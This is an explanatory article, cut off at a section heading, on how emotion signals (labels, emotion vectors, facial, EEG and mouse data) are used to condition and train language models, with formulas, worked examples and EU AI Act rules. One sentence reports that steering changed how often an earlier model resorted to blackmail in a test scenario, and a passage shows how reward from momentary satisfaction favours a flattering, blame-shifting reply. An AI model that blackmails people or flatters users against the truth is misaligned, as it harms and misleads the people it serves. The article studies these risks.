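# Affective signals in language models: using emotion to shape outputs to human expectations

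## Affect, conditioning and human expectations: the basic notions

Affective signals are measurable quantities that researchers treat as carrying information about emotion, such as the label "angry", an automatic classifier's score, an emoji under a message, a facial movement or a brain recording. Developers use these signals to shape the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that a model writes sadly when someone asks for a sad poem or calms an upset reader. The work belongs to affective computing, a field that took shape in the 1990s. *A Review of Affective Generation Models* (Nie and Zhan, 2022) divides the field into recognising a person's emotional state and generating expressions that influence it. Many of the text generators it surveys required the user to enter the desired emotion along with the message. Current models also respond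 to emotion that nobody has stated explicitly, and companies train them on people's judgements of their replies.

Suppose a student writes to a chatbot, "I failed the exam and I'm sure the teacher hates me." A fitting reply depends on what the student feels, which can be described in more than one way.

### An emotion as a word and as a point

Affect broadly means emotion and mood, but psychologists also use the word more narrowly. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, starts from core affect, the feeling of being well or unwell, sluggish or worked up, which a person has at every moment. He compares it to felt body temperature. In his account, a mood is core affect that lasts and is not about anything in particular, while fear or anger begins when the person attributes the feeling to something. The student's distress about an exam and a teacher is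 therefore an emotion, whereas waking up low a week later without knowing why would be a mood.

The familiar way to describe an emotion is by category. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and Robert Plutchik proposed eight. Critics object that such lists differ in how many emotions they count as basic. The choice of list also limits which labels are available. What the student feels could plausibly be called shame, but someone using Ekman's six to label messages must pick sadness, fear or anger instead.

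The alternative is to give the emotion coordinates. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from powerless to in control; the three together go by the abbreviation VAD. Dominance is the least intuitive of them. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, a list of human ratings for some 55,000 English words and phrases, separates it from valence with two examples: a flower petal is pleasant and weak, a tyrant unpleasant and strong. Russell and his colleague Albert Mehrabian published coordinates for emotion words in 1977, which *Enhancing Cognitive Models of Emotions with Representation Learning* (2021) reprints. Four of them could describe the student:

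| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sad | −0.64 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| ashamed | −0.57 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| afraid | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| angry | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

Anger and fear have almost the same valence and arousal but differ by 0.68 in dominance. This difference matters because a reply that suits an angry student would not suit a frightened one. Some psychologists nevertheless treat dominance as a judgement about a feeling's causes and consequences rather than as part of the feeling itself.

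The student's message shows two weaknesses of coordinates. They omit what the emotion is about, so shame at one's own failure and shame at a teacher's contempt can share a point. They are also subject to measurement error. The reprinted list gives "devastated" a valence of +0.14, slightly pleasant, which few English speakers would accept. A word's coordinates can also differ from those of the person using it. Mohammad's raters judged what a term "is often associated with", so a low score for "failed" describes the word, and a student who never wanted to take the subject may write it with relief.

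### Whose emotion?

Three emotions are in play when a model answers the student, and a sentence such as "the model detected sadness" can blur them.

One emotion is the user's own, which nobody observes directly. The text is evidence for it, but that evidence can mislead. For example, a program that counts emotional keywords and classifies "hates" as anger would label the student's message angry, even though the word describes what the student supposes the teacher feels.

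Another affective signal is the emotion that the output should convey, which need not match the user's. A reply that sounded as ashamed as the student would not help; patience and some warmth would be more appropriate.

The last is the emotion represented inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). An emotion vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They wrote eight user messages whose emotion differs from that of a sensible reply, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's tip.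 They then measured the strength of the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the last token before the reply. The two readings barely correlated (r = 0.11). The reading just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotion measured across the reply's opening words, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message. Eight messages is a small sample, but the result fits a larger comparison in the same study, in which the directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular.

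The internal representation can also follow the danger of a situation rather than the feeling either speaker expresses. In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector grew stronger on the user's cheerful words.

None of this implies that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does. Researchers also dispute how much the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used only static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text, to reproduce much of the evidence that emotion concepts can be read from a model's activations. This suggests that reading an emotion from the activations shows little more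 than how words are used in text. The stronger evidence comes from changing the activations and watching the output change.

### Where a signal can enter

Conditioning means making a model's output depend on a signal. A language model can be written as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible reply $y$ given the text $x$. A signal can act on the policy through the input, the activations, or training.

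A signal added to the model's input may be an instruction ("answer gently") or a classifier's label ("the user seems ashamed"). An early system, *Affect-LM* (Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues, 2017), took an emotion category and a strength as separate numbers. The rule becomes $\pi(y \mid x, s)$, where $s$ is the signal, and the model itself does not change. The user's own wording works in the same way. If the student had written "I failed the exam; how do I find out what the teacher thinks of my work?", the reply would probably be drier and more practical, though the situation would be much the same.

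Steering changes the model's activations while it generates text. Engineers replace an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is an emotion vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The student's message stays the same. With a "calm" vector, one would expect a more measured reply with fewer exclamation marks, but the vector doesn't specify what to tell the student about the teacher. Steering can also affect more than tone. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it changed which activities the model preferred and how often an earlier version of the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario.

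Training changes the model's weights, the numbers it keeps between conversations. This is a borderline case of conditioning, because no emotional signal has to be present when the student writes. The reply still depends on the signals used in training, because different signals would have produced a different model and a different reply. An instruction can change with every message, whereas a trained behavior affects every user unless something in the input overrides it.

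Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies, token by token. The affective signal determines which examples are used. If they were a school counsellor's answers to upset pupils, the model's reply to the student would come to sound like the counsellor. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same message and a record of which reply someone preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward may come directly from an affective signal, such as a heart emoji from the student or the mood that a simulated user (a second language model playing the student) reports after reading the reply. Developers often combine these methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning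 from human feedback, which uses fine-tuning, then recorded preferences, then a reward, as the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences.

### From preferences to a reward, and from a reward to a model

Here are two replies to the student. Reply $a$ is "That's so unfair. Some teachers just take against people, and you deserve better." Reply $b$ is "I'm sorry, that's a rough day. A failed exam doesn't show what your teacher thinks of you, though. Did something else happen?"

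The usual model of preferences, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, assumes that each reply has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between the scores sets the odds of the choice:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ as an answer to message $x$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $a$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers find the scores by training a reward model, adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

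Predictions depend only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding ten points to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 12 does not mean that the reader is happy, and scores for two different messages are not comparable. Pooling people's choices can also hide disagreement. If half of all students strongly prefer $a$ and the other half strongly prefer $b$, the pooled choices split evenly and the two replies receive the same score, just as they would if no student had a preference.

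Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that training may change, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with those weights, and $D$ for the collection of messages used in training. The first term, with $\mathbb{E}$ for expected value, is the average reward over messages $x$ from $D$ and replies $y$ that the policy itself writes. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the original model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far it has moved. For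 each message, this is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over replies drawn from the new policy, which is zero when the two policies agree. The penalty is then averaged over the messages, and $\beta$ sets its strength. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

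The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In an invented example, the original model chooses only between the two replies, giving $a$ 20% of the time and $b$ 80%. Reply $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, which corresponds to 73% of readers preferring $a$. The trained model gives $a$ 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 97% with $\beta = 0.2$. With a weak penalty, the model therefore almost always gives $a$, even though 27% of readers prefer $b$.

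Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same relation in reverse. The best policy determines the reward up to a constant for each message, and that constant cancels in the preference formula. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to recorded choices, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

### Three things that people may expect

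Neither formula specifies what $r$ measures. If the aim is to meet human expectations, "expectations" can mean at least three things, and the student's case shows how they differ.

The first sense is requested emotion, where the output conveys the emotion that someone asked for. The person who asked may not be the reader. A company may instruct its chatbot to sound cheerful, and "Chin up! It's only one exam, you've got this!" follows that instruction but quite possibly makes the student feel worse. The requested text may also be meant for somebody else. If the student wants help with a furious letter to the teacher, the letter should sound furious, but the chatbot should not sound furious with the student.

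Satisfaction in the moment means that the user feels better, or reacts well, when reading the reply. Reply $a$ has a good chance of achieving this because it takes the student's side and shifts the blame.

Considered judgement is what the user would approve of if they were informed and had reflected, which includes the reply being true. Reply $a$ fails because the model has no evidence about the teacher beyond the student's suspicion. The kinder reply, "I'm sure your teacher doesn't hate you", is more pleasant to believe but fails for the same reason. Reply $b$ passes because it distinguishes what the exam shows from what it doesn't show, and asks for the missing facts.

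A true reply can still fall short of expectations in this third sense. "One failed exam is not evidence of hatred. Review the chapters you got wrong" contains nothing false, but the student might still judge it, a month later and in good spirits, a poor answer to someone in distress. A reply can also satisfy the student's considered judgement without including every truth at once. The student may later be glad that the talk about study habits waited until the next day.

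The three senses differ in how easy they are to measure. Readers or a classifier can check whether a text sounds cheerful. A rating or an emoji records satisfaction, if imperfectly. Considered judgement is what a person would think under conditions that mostly do not hold when the reply arrives, so researchers can only approximate it, for example by asking the student again after a conversation with the teacher, or by giving independent judges the facts. A reward built from immediate reactions therefore measures satisfaction, and it serves considered judgement only as far as the two agree. If $a$ collects more hearts than $b$, the objective raises the probability of $a$. The penalty slows this down, but it measures distance from the original model, not whether either reply is true.

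## Collecting and validating affective signals

A reward built from people's reactions contains any mistakes researchers made in recording and interpreting those reactions. Some of these mistakes come from ambiguous labels. "This message is angry," for example, can describe the writer's feeling, the message itself or a reader's impression.

### What a label records

Felt emotion is what a person feels, expressed emotion is what their words, voice or face display, and perceived emotion is what an observer attributes to them. The student who failed the exam may feel ashamed, write a message that displays resentment, and seem angry to an annotator (someone who labels texts for a dataset). An actor playing a grieving father expresses grief he may not feel. A customer who types "Great, another update" expresses annoyance, which one reader recognizes and another mistakes for pleasure.

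Researchers have to ask people what they felt, and the answers depend on each person's honesty and memory. Perceived emotion is easier to collect because any number of annotators can judge the same text, and large text datasets mostly record these judgments. A classifier trained on such a dataset predicts what annotators would say about a message. Its score for "anger" is evidence about the writer's feelings only as far as annotators can tell those feelings from text.

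Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that research on faces has suffered from the same confusion. They say psychologists who treated expressions as direct readouts of feeling did not separate how people produce expressions, how accurately observers infer the feeling behind them, and how observers respond to an expression's appearance regardless of what the person feels. When viewers name the emotion in a posed photograph, their answers can't show how well people read feelings, because the person photographed may not have felt that emotion.

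The right label depends on how the developer will use it. When a model is asked to express an emotion, perceived emotion is the correct target, because a sad poem succeeds if readers find it sad. A chatbot that adapts its tone to an upset user needs labels of felt emotion.

### How far annotators agree

The simplest check on perceived emotion is whether annotators give the same text the same label. The raw share of matching labels overstates their agreement, because two people who labelled at random would sometimes match too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

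$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, two annotators read 100 messages and mark the ones that express anger and the ones that express grief.

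| | Both mark it | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 80% | 0.53 |
| Grief | 1 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 92% | 0.16 |

For anger, the first annotator marks 25 messages and the second marks 35. By chance, they would both mark 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of the messages and both leave 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75% unmarked, so $p_e$ is 0.575 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53. For grief, each annotator marks 5% of the messages, so $p_e$ is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16, despite 92% agreement. Almost all of that agreement comes from messages that neither annotator marks, and they agree on only one of the nine messages that at least one of them marks.

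*A German Gold-Standard Dataset for Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) shows the same pattern in real data, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators. Raw agreement was particularly high for fear, positive surprise and negative surprise, which also had the lowest kappas, as expected for rarely used labels. Both measures rose in a second round of labelling, after the annotators had discussed their work. Annotators can learn to apply a definition consistently by discussing it, but they still won't know what the writer felt.

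*GoEmotions* (2020) is a much larger dataset, with 58,009 comments from the forum site Reddit. Its 82 raters could choose from 27 emotions and "neutral", and three or five of them saw each comment. As *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports, at least two raters agreed on some label for 94% of the comments, but at least three did so for only 31%. For each emotion separately, Cohen's kappa between two randomly drawn ratings came out as follows:

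| Emotion | Kappa |
|---|---|
| gratitude | 0.749 |
| love | 0.555 |
| fear | 0.394 |
| anger | 0.307 |
| annoyance | 0.192 |
| disappointment | 0.184 |
| grief | 0.095 |

People often express gratitude with a stock word such as "thanks", which probably explains gratitude's high score. Annoyance and disappointment have no such marker and overlap with similar emotions. Raters also had little information to work with, since half the comments had 12 tokens or fewer and names and religions were masked.

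Other datasets report higher agreement between annotators. *ArPanEmo* (2023), a collection of Arabic posts from the COVID-19 pandemic with ten labels and three annotations per post, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. That figure covers all ten labels together, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for single emotions in *GoEmotions*.

Two annotators can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still be wrong. For example, both may label the student angry when the student is ashamed. A low kappa doesn't prove that the annotators were careless, because some texts support two readings. Developers who settle such cases by majority vote discard the second reading, much as pooling preferences hides a split between two groups of readers.

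### The objection to reading emotions from faces

Facial expressions seem to show more directly what someone feels. On the classical view, which *When You're Smiling* traces to Darwin, each emotion has a core facial configuration that identifies it, and departures from that configuration have other causes, such as a social rule about what to show or an effort to suppress the expression.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made the best-known case against this view in a 2019 review. Their objection can be set out in steps:

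1. To read an emotion from a face, an observer needs expressions that are reliable, meaning that people who feel the emotion usually make the expression. The expressions must also be specific, meaning that people who make the expression usually feel that emotion and not another.
2. People often feel an emotion without making the expected expression. Someone who is angry may scowl, cry, smile or keep a straight face.
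3. People make the same expression in different states. Someone who scowls may be angry, or may be concentrating.
4. These relations also vary with the situation and the culture, so a rule that works in one setting can fail in another.
5. A facial movement on its own therefore doesn't show which emotion a person feels.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* offers evidence for the steps about reliability and specificity. Actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and raters scored the scenarios for 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial configurations with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers' judgements of the faces also depended on whether they saw the scenarios with the photographs. Because the actors were posing, this is evidence about how people portray emotions, and only indirectly about what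 faces do when people feel them.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides serious evidence on the other side. It analysed thousands of natural reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial response to a video was a highly accurate predictor of the average emotion that viewers reported, although individuals varied a great deal and people in different cultures displayed emotion differently. These results are compatible with the objection, which concerns one face at one moment. Averaging across viewers cancels much of the individual variation, so the average response is good evidence about a video even if one viewer's smile is weak evidence about what that viewer feels.

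### Faces as predictors of preference

A developer can accept the objection and still argue that facial reactions are useful for training a model, as long as smiles are more common for outputs that people prefer. The developer doesn't need to know whether a smile means amusement or relief.

A smile can be weak evidence that one viewer likes an output and still help rank outputs when many viewers respond. Suppose viewers like half of all outputs, and smile at 60% of those they like and 30% of those they dislike. One smile then raises the probability that the viewer likes the output only from 50% to 67%. But if 100 viewers all like an output, about 60 will smile, compared with about 30 if they all dislike it. Pooling responses this way works only if the errors are unrelated to the output. If some outputs make people smile for a reason other than liking them, adding viewers makes the wrong ranking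 look more certain.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of signal without naming emotions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers (+6 points), crash into roadblocks (−1) and crash into parked cars (−5). Their pay rose with the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. The experimenters told them only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes". Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from video of their reactions, and a neural network learned to use this data to predict which of the three rewards the taxi had just received.

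The researchers measured how well the network ranked the three kinds of event by value. On episodes held out from training, it did better than chance (p = 0.0024) when it had also learned from hand-marked gestures, such as smiles and eye-rolls, and their positive or negative tone. Without these marks, it still did better than chance (p = 0.0207). The task is hard for people too. When the six researchers watched the viewers' faces alongside a game display that hid what the objects were, only one of them ranked the events significantly better than chance.

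The network's predictions were also useful for learning. With ten new viewers, a taxi that adjusted its behaviour to live reactions earned more than a random policy in nine sessions. Cui and colleagues then applied the network to recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish, watched by 14 of the original participants. Its ranking of eight recordings had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where guesswork scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

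These results support the developer's reply, but the conditions were favourable. The baseline was guesswork, the viewers' pay depended on the score, and they had nothing else to look at, whereas a person reading a chatbot's answer may be thinking about something unrelated.

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) had already used facial expressions to improve a generative model. Their model, Sketch RNN, draws cats, crabs and other things, each from a list of 128 numbers that encodes the drawing. In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, they compared ratings of the sketches with scores from an expression detector. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (r = 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

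The researchers then recorded 28 viewers' reactions to 334 sketches. One network learned to predict the expression scores from the 128 numbers that represent a sketch, and another learned to shift those numbers towards sketches with better predicted scores. In blind comparisons, 79 people chose the new model's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times (62% to 38%). These choices are stronger evidence than more smiles would have been, because they don't depend on the expression detector.

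The detector's emotion names did not affect the results of this experiment. The researchers would have obtained the same drawings if they had called the scores A, B, C and D. One of the names, "concentration", is hardly an emotion. The scores were useful because they correlated with ratings, and the researchers had to measure that correlation before they knew which expressions to reward.

Jaques and colleagues also saw how the correlation can fail. Viewers smiled at the idea of a computer that draws, and at their own faces in the webcam window. Those smiles do limited harm if they are equally common for every sketch. But one viewer beamed at a scribble, and a model trained on such reactions could learn to make amusingly bad drawings. The signal also drifted, with detected sadness rising as a person saw more sketches (r = 0.25).

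The reply therefore works for outputs such as a taxi's route or a drawing of a cat, where viewers can see at once whether they have got what they want. But if the student smiles when a chatbot answers "Some teachers just take against people", the smile may accurately show satisfaction in the moment. A better camera would measure that satisfaction more precisely, but the satisfaction would be no closer to the student's considered judgement.

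### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It can capture reactions that don't show on the face, and researchers have tried it as feedback for generative models. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used recordings of people reading film reviews. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) studied people talking to a voice assistant. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed people computer-generated images, and *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) recorded people as they compared pairs of replies from models that handle both images and text.

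| Study | Participants | What the decoder predicted | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Oseki | 12 | Which of two review sentences is more positive | 82.9% | 79.3% from text alone, 75.4% from text plus noise |
| Mihić Zidar and colleagues, workload | 2 | Mental arithmetic or rest | 67.8% and 81.0% | Chance threshold of 54.1% |
| Mihić Zidar and colleagues, agreement | 2 | Cursor jump towards or away from a target | 67.4% and 64.1% | Chance threshold of 56.2% |
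| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | Whether the viewer rates an image satisfactory | 80.7% | 50% by guessing |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | 21 | Which of two replies the person prefers | No gain when added to reward models | Reward models alone; EEG did beat noise |

None of these decoders was trained on participants' reports of their emotions. Harada and Oseki come closest, but they predicted the sentiment label of the text. Participants read single sentences and judged their tone, and the researchers then turned the labels into "preferences" by ranking positive sentences above neutral and negative ones. This ranking may not match what readers actually prefer, since a reader may well prefer a scathing review to a gushing one.

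Adding EEG raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over text alone when the decoder was built on the language model Llama-3-8B, and by 2.5 points with a version of that model tuned to follow instructions. The gap is larger when EEG is compared with noise, but that comparison overstates the benefit of EEG, because feeding a decoder hundreds of meaningless numbers makes it less accurate than one given only the text.

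Harada and Oseki next used the decoded preferences to train GPT-2-large, an older language model, by direct preference optimisation. Its reviews became more positive, about as much as after training on people's explicit sentiment ratings. But it was also positive when it should have continued a negative opinion. Given the opening of a negative review that asked whether anyone needs a 77-minute film on its subject, the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film.

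The study of spoken dialogue measured mental effort and violated expectations. Its accuracies come from calibration tasks done before any conversation. To calibrate the workload decoder, participants alternated between subtraction and rest. They then played a ten-round spelling game with the assistant. Decoded workload rose over the rounds for both participants, but the rise was significant for only one (p = 0.08 for the other). The "agreement" decoder learned from cursor movements on a grid and then ran while the assistant completed sentences with expected or odd words. Its output fluctuated throughout and showed no clear response to those words. Mihić Zidar and colleagues did not test this output statistically in the dialogue.

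That decoder looks for the brain's response to an event that doesn't fit a goal or expectation, so "agreement" is a misleading name for its target. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a related signal, the error-related potential, as an automatic response to a perceived error. A reader can notice a wrong date without feeling much about it, or be moved by a story that contains no mistake. If a developer managed to use such a signal as a reward in conversation, it might penalise true but unexpected statements along with false ones.

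The image interface uses EEG to detect satisfaction. Each participant viewed 130 images and rated each one "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied" twice. The researchers dropped the trials in which the two ratings differed, which excluded the hard cases, where people were unsure. The decoder also used the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, when participants were deciding on the rating they had been asked to give. Its 80.7% accuracy under these conditions doesn't show that satisfaction is equally easy to detect in someone who is simply looking at images.

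Zhang and colleagues then connected the decoder to image generators. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a second model compared the image with the request and rewrote the prompt, up to five times. With GPT-4o Image as the generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. The researchers attribute the steady improvement to the EEG, but the experiment had no control in which the second model rewrote the prompt without EEG or in response to a random signal. Since the EEG only determined whether to continue, the rewriting itself may account for most of the gain.

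*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* used a tougher comparison, against reward models that already predict preferences from the replies. Real EEG did better than noise, so it contained some information about preference. But it hadn't yet improved on the reward models, which suggests that it adds little or that the method of combining the two was too crude to extract what it adds. Work on another technique, which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, is at a similar exploratory stage. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded 25 people in tasks with a robot and two simple video games, aiming to relate the signals to how well an agent performs.

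### Mouse and gaze data

A signal can predict preference without any connection to emotion. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 online workers who questioned chatbots about topics they had chosen. The workers compared two replies side by side 695 times. Reward models that saw only the text predicted their choices with about 55% accuracy, barely above chance (50%). Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%, compared with 63% for the mouse alone and 61% for gaze alone.

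The useful features describe how people read. Workers tended to prefer the reply that they spent more time on and read further into. Mouse data was most informative for long replies, because people had to move the mouse to the text in order to scroll. These behaviors don't establish what a reader felt, since someone may linger because they are delighted, confused, or checking a doubtful sentence. When a user adds an emoji under a message or sends an irritated follow-up, by contrast, they at least appear to be expressing a reaction.

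The 64% can't be compared with the 81% for EEG and images, because many of the images had glaring faults, such as the wrong number of objects, whereas the workers were choosing between competent replies on subjects they knew little about. They would have missed many factual errors, so their choices measure satisfaction. Neither mouse movements nor EEG can reveal a judgement that the reader couldn't make.

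The study also shows that the most accurate reward model does not always produce the best language model. Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 10. Text-based predictions improved the average score by 0.12. Adding mouse and gaze data improved it by 0.19. Adding only mouse data improved it by 0.35, even though those predictions were slightly less accurate than the ones that also used gaze. The researchers suspect that the combined version overfitted to noise in the webcam data. They checked the automatic scores against human judges on only 30 prompts, and those judges agreed weakly with one another, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

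### Emotion recognition in EU law

In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) governs products that use such signals. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial video fits this definition, and brain recordings very probably do. The content of a typed message does not, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude emotion inferred from text alone, but they include emotion inferred from the way someone types.

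The Act's preamble includes satisfaction and amusement among emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A developer who says that a system "only predicts satisfaction" may therefore have a good scientific answer to Barrett and still fall under the law. It is less clear whether the law covers mouse tracking, because mouse movements are behavioural, but a system that uses them to predict which of two replies a person will choose doesn't obviously infer an emotion or an intention.

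Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school may not use AI to infer from webcam footage how pupils feel about their exam results. The ban does not cover a commercial chatbot that a student uses at home.

Other uses carry duties, and amendments in 2026 changed some of the dates on which they apply. The EU's legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The regulation adds prohibitions concerning AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and keeps the ban on emotion recognition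 at work and in education.

Article 50(3) requires a company that deploys a permitted emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. agentliability-eu's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* lists this duty as unchanged by the amendments. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the date Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives for the transparency rules of Article 50. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

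The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings heavier obligations such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, confirms that the amendments moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a chatbot that watches the student's face at home has to disclose that it is inferring emotions, but the Act's high-risk rules do not require its maker to manage the risk that it infers them wrongly.

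## Asking for an output with a given emotion

Today a user who wants a sad text types a request for one. Early systems took the emotion as a separate setting, which makes the mechanism easier to see.

### An emotion term in each word's score

Ghosh and colleagues trained Affect-LM, their 2017 system, mainly on transcripts of 11,700 telephone conversations between strangers. Like other language models, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well the word continues the text, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Affect-LM adds a term for how well the word fits an emotion:

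$$P(w = i \mid c, e) = \frac{\exp\big(U_i^{\top} f(c) + \beta\, V_i^{\top} g(e) + b_i\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(U_j^{\top} f(c) + \beta\, V_j^{\top} g(e) + b_j\big)}$$

Here $i$ is a candidate for the next word $w$, $c$ is the text so far, and $e$ is the requested emotion. The networks $f$ and $g$ turn the text and the emotion into lists of numbers. For each word, the model learns two more lists, $U_i$ for its fit with the text and $V_i$ for its fit with the emotion. It also learns a constant $b_i$ that reflects how common the word is. The user sets the strength of the emotion, $\beta$, and at $\beta = 0$ the emotion has no effect.

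Suppose the text so far is "I feel so" and the only candidate next words are "good" and "sad", which score 2 and 1 without the emotion term. The user requests sadness, which adds $\beta$ to the score of "sad" and nothing to the score of "good". With $\beta = 1$, the two words tie. With $\beta = 3$, "sad" scores 4 to 2 for "good" and gets 88% of the probability.

The same bonus applies at every position in the sentence, including positions where "sad" would be ungrammatical. After "I feel so sad", the sentence needs a word such as "because". If "because" scores 6 and a second "sad" scores 0, the probabilities of "sad" at the two positions are as follows:

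| Strength β | "sad" after "I feel so" | "sad" after "I feel so sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 5% |

Setting the emotion strength high enough to make an emotional word likely where it fits also makes that word twenty times more likely where it doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues note that if the strength kept increasing, the model would eventually produce only emotional words, with no grammar.

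Two people rated more than 200 generated sentences on seven-point scales for emotions, valence and grammar. Greater strength raised the ratings for the requested emotion when that was happiness, anger, sadness or anxiety. Grammar ratings fell significantly at the two highest strengths for sad and anxious sentences, and only at the highest for positive and generally negative ones. They did not fall significantly for angry sentences, but raters could not reliably tell whether those sentences were angry, sad or anxious.

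That confusion probably comes partly from how the model learned its categories. During training, a program looked up the preceding words in a dictionary that sorts words by emotion. "I will fight in the war" counted as angry because of its vocabulary. Affect-LM therefore learned "angry" as, roughly, the kind of text that follows words on the anger list.

### The same control on a pretrained model

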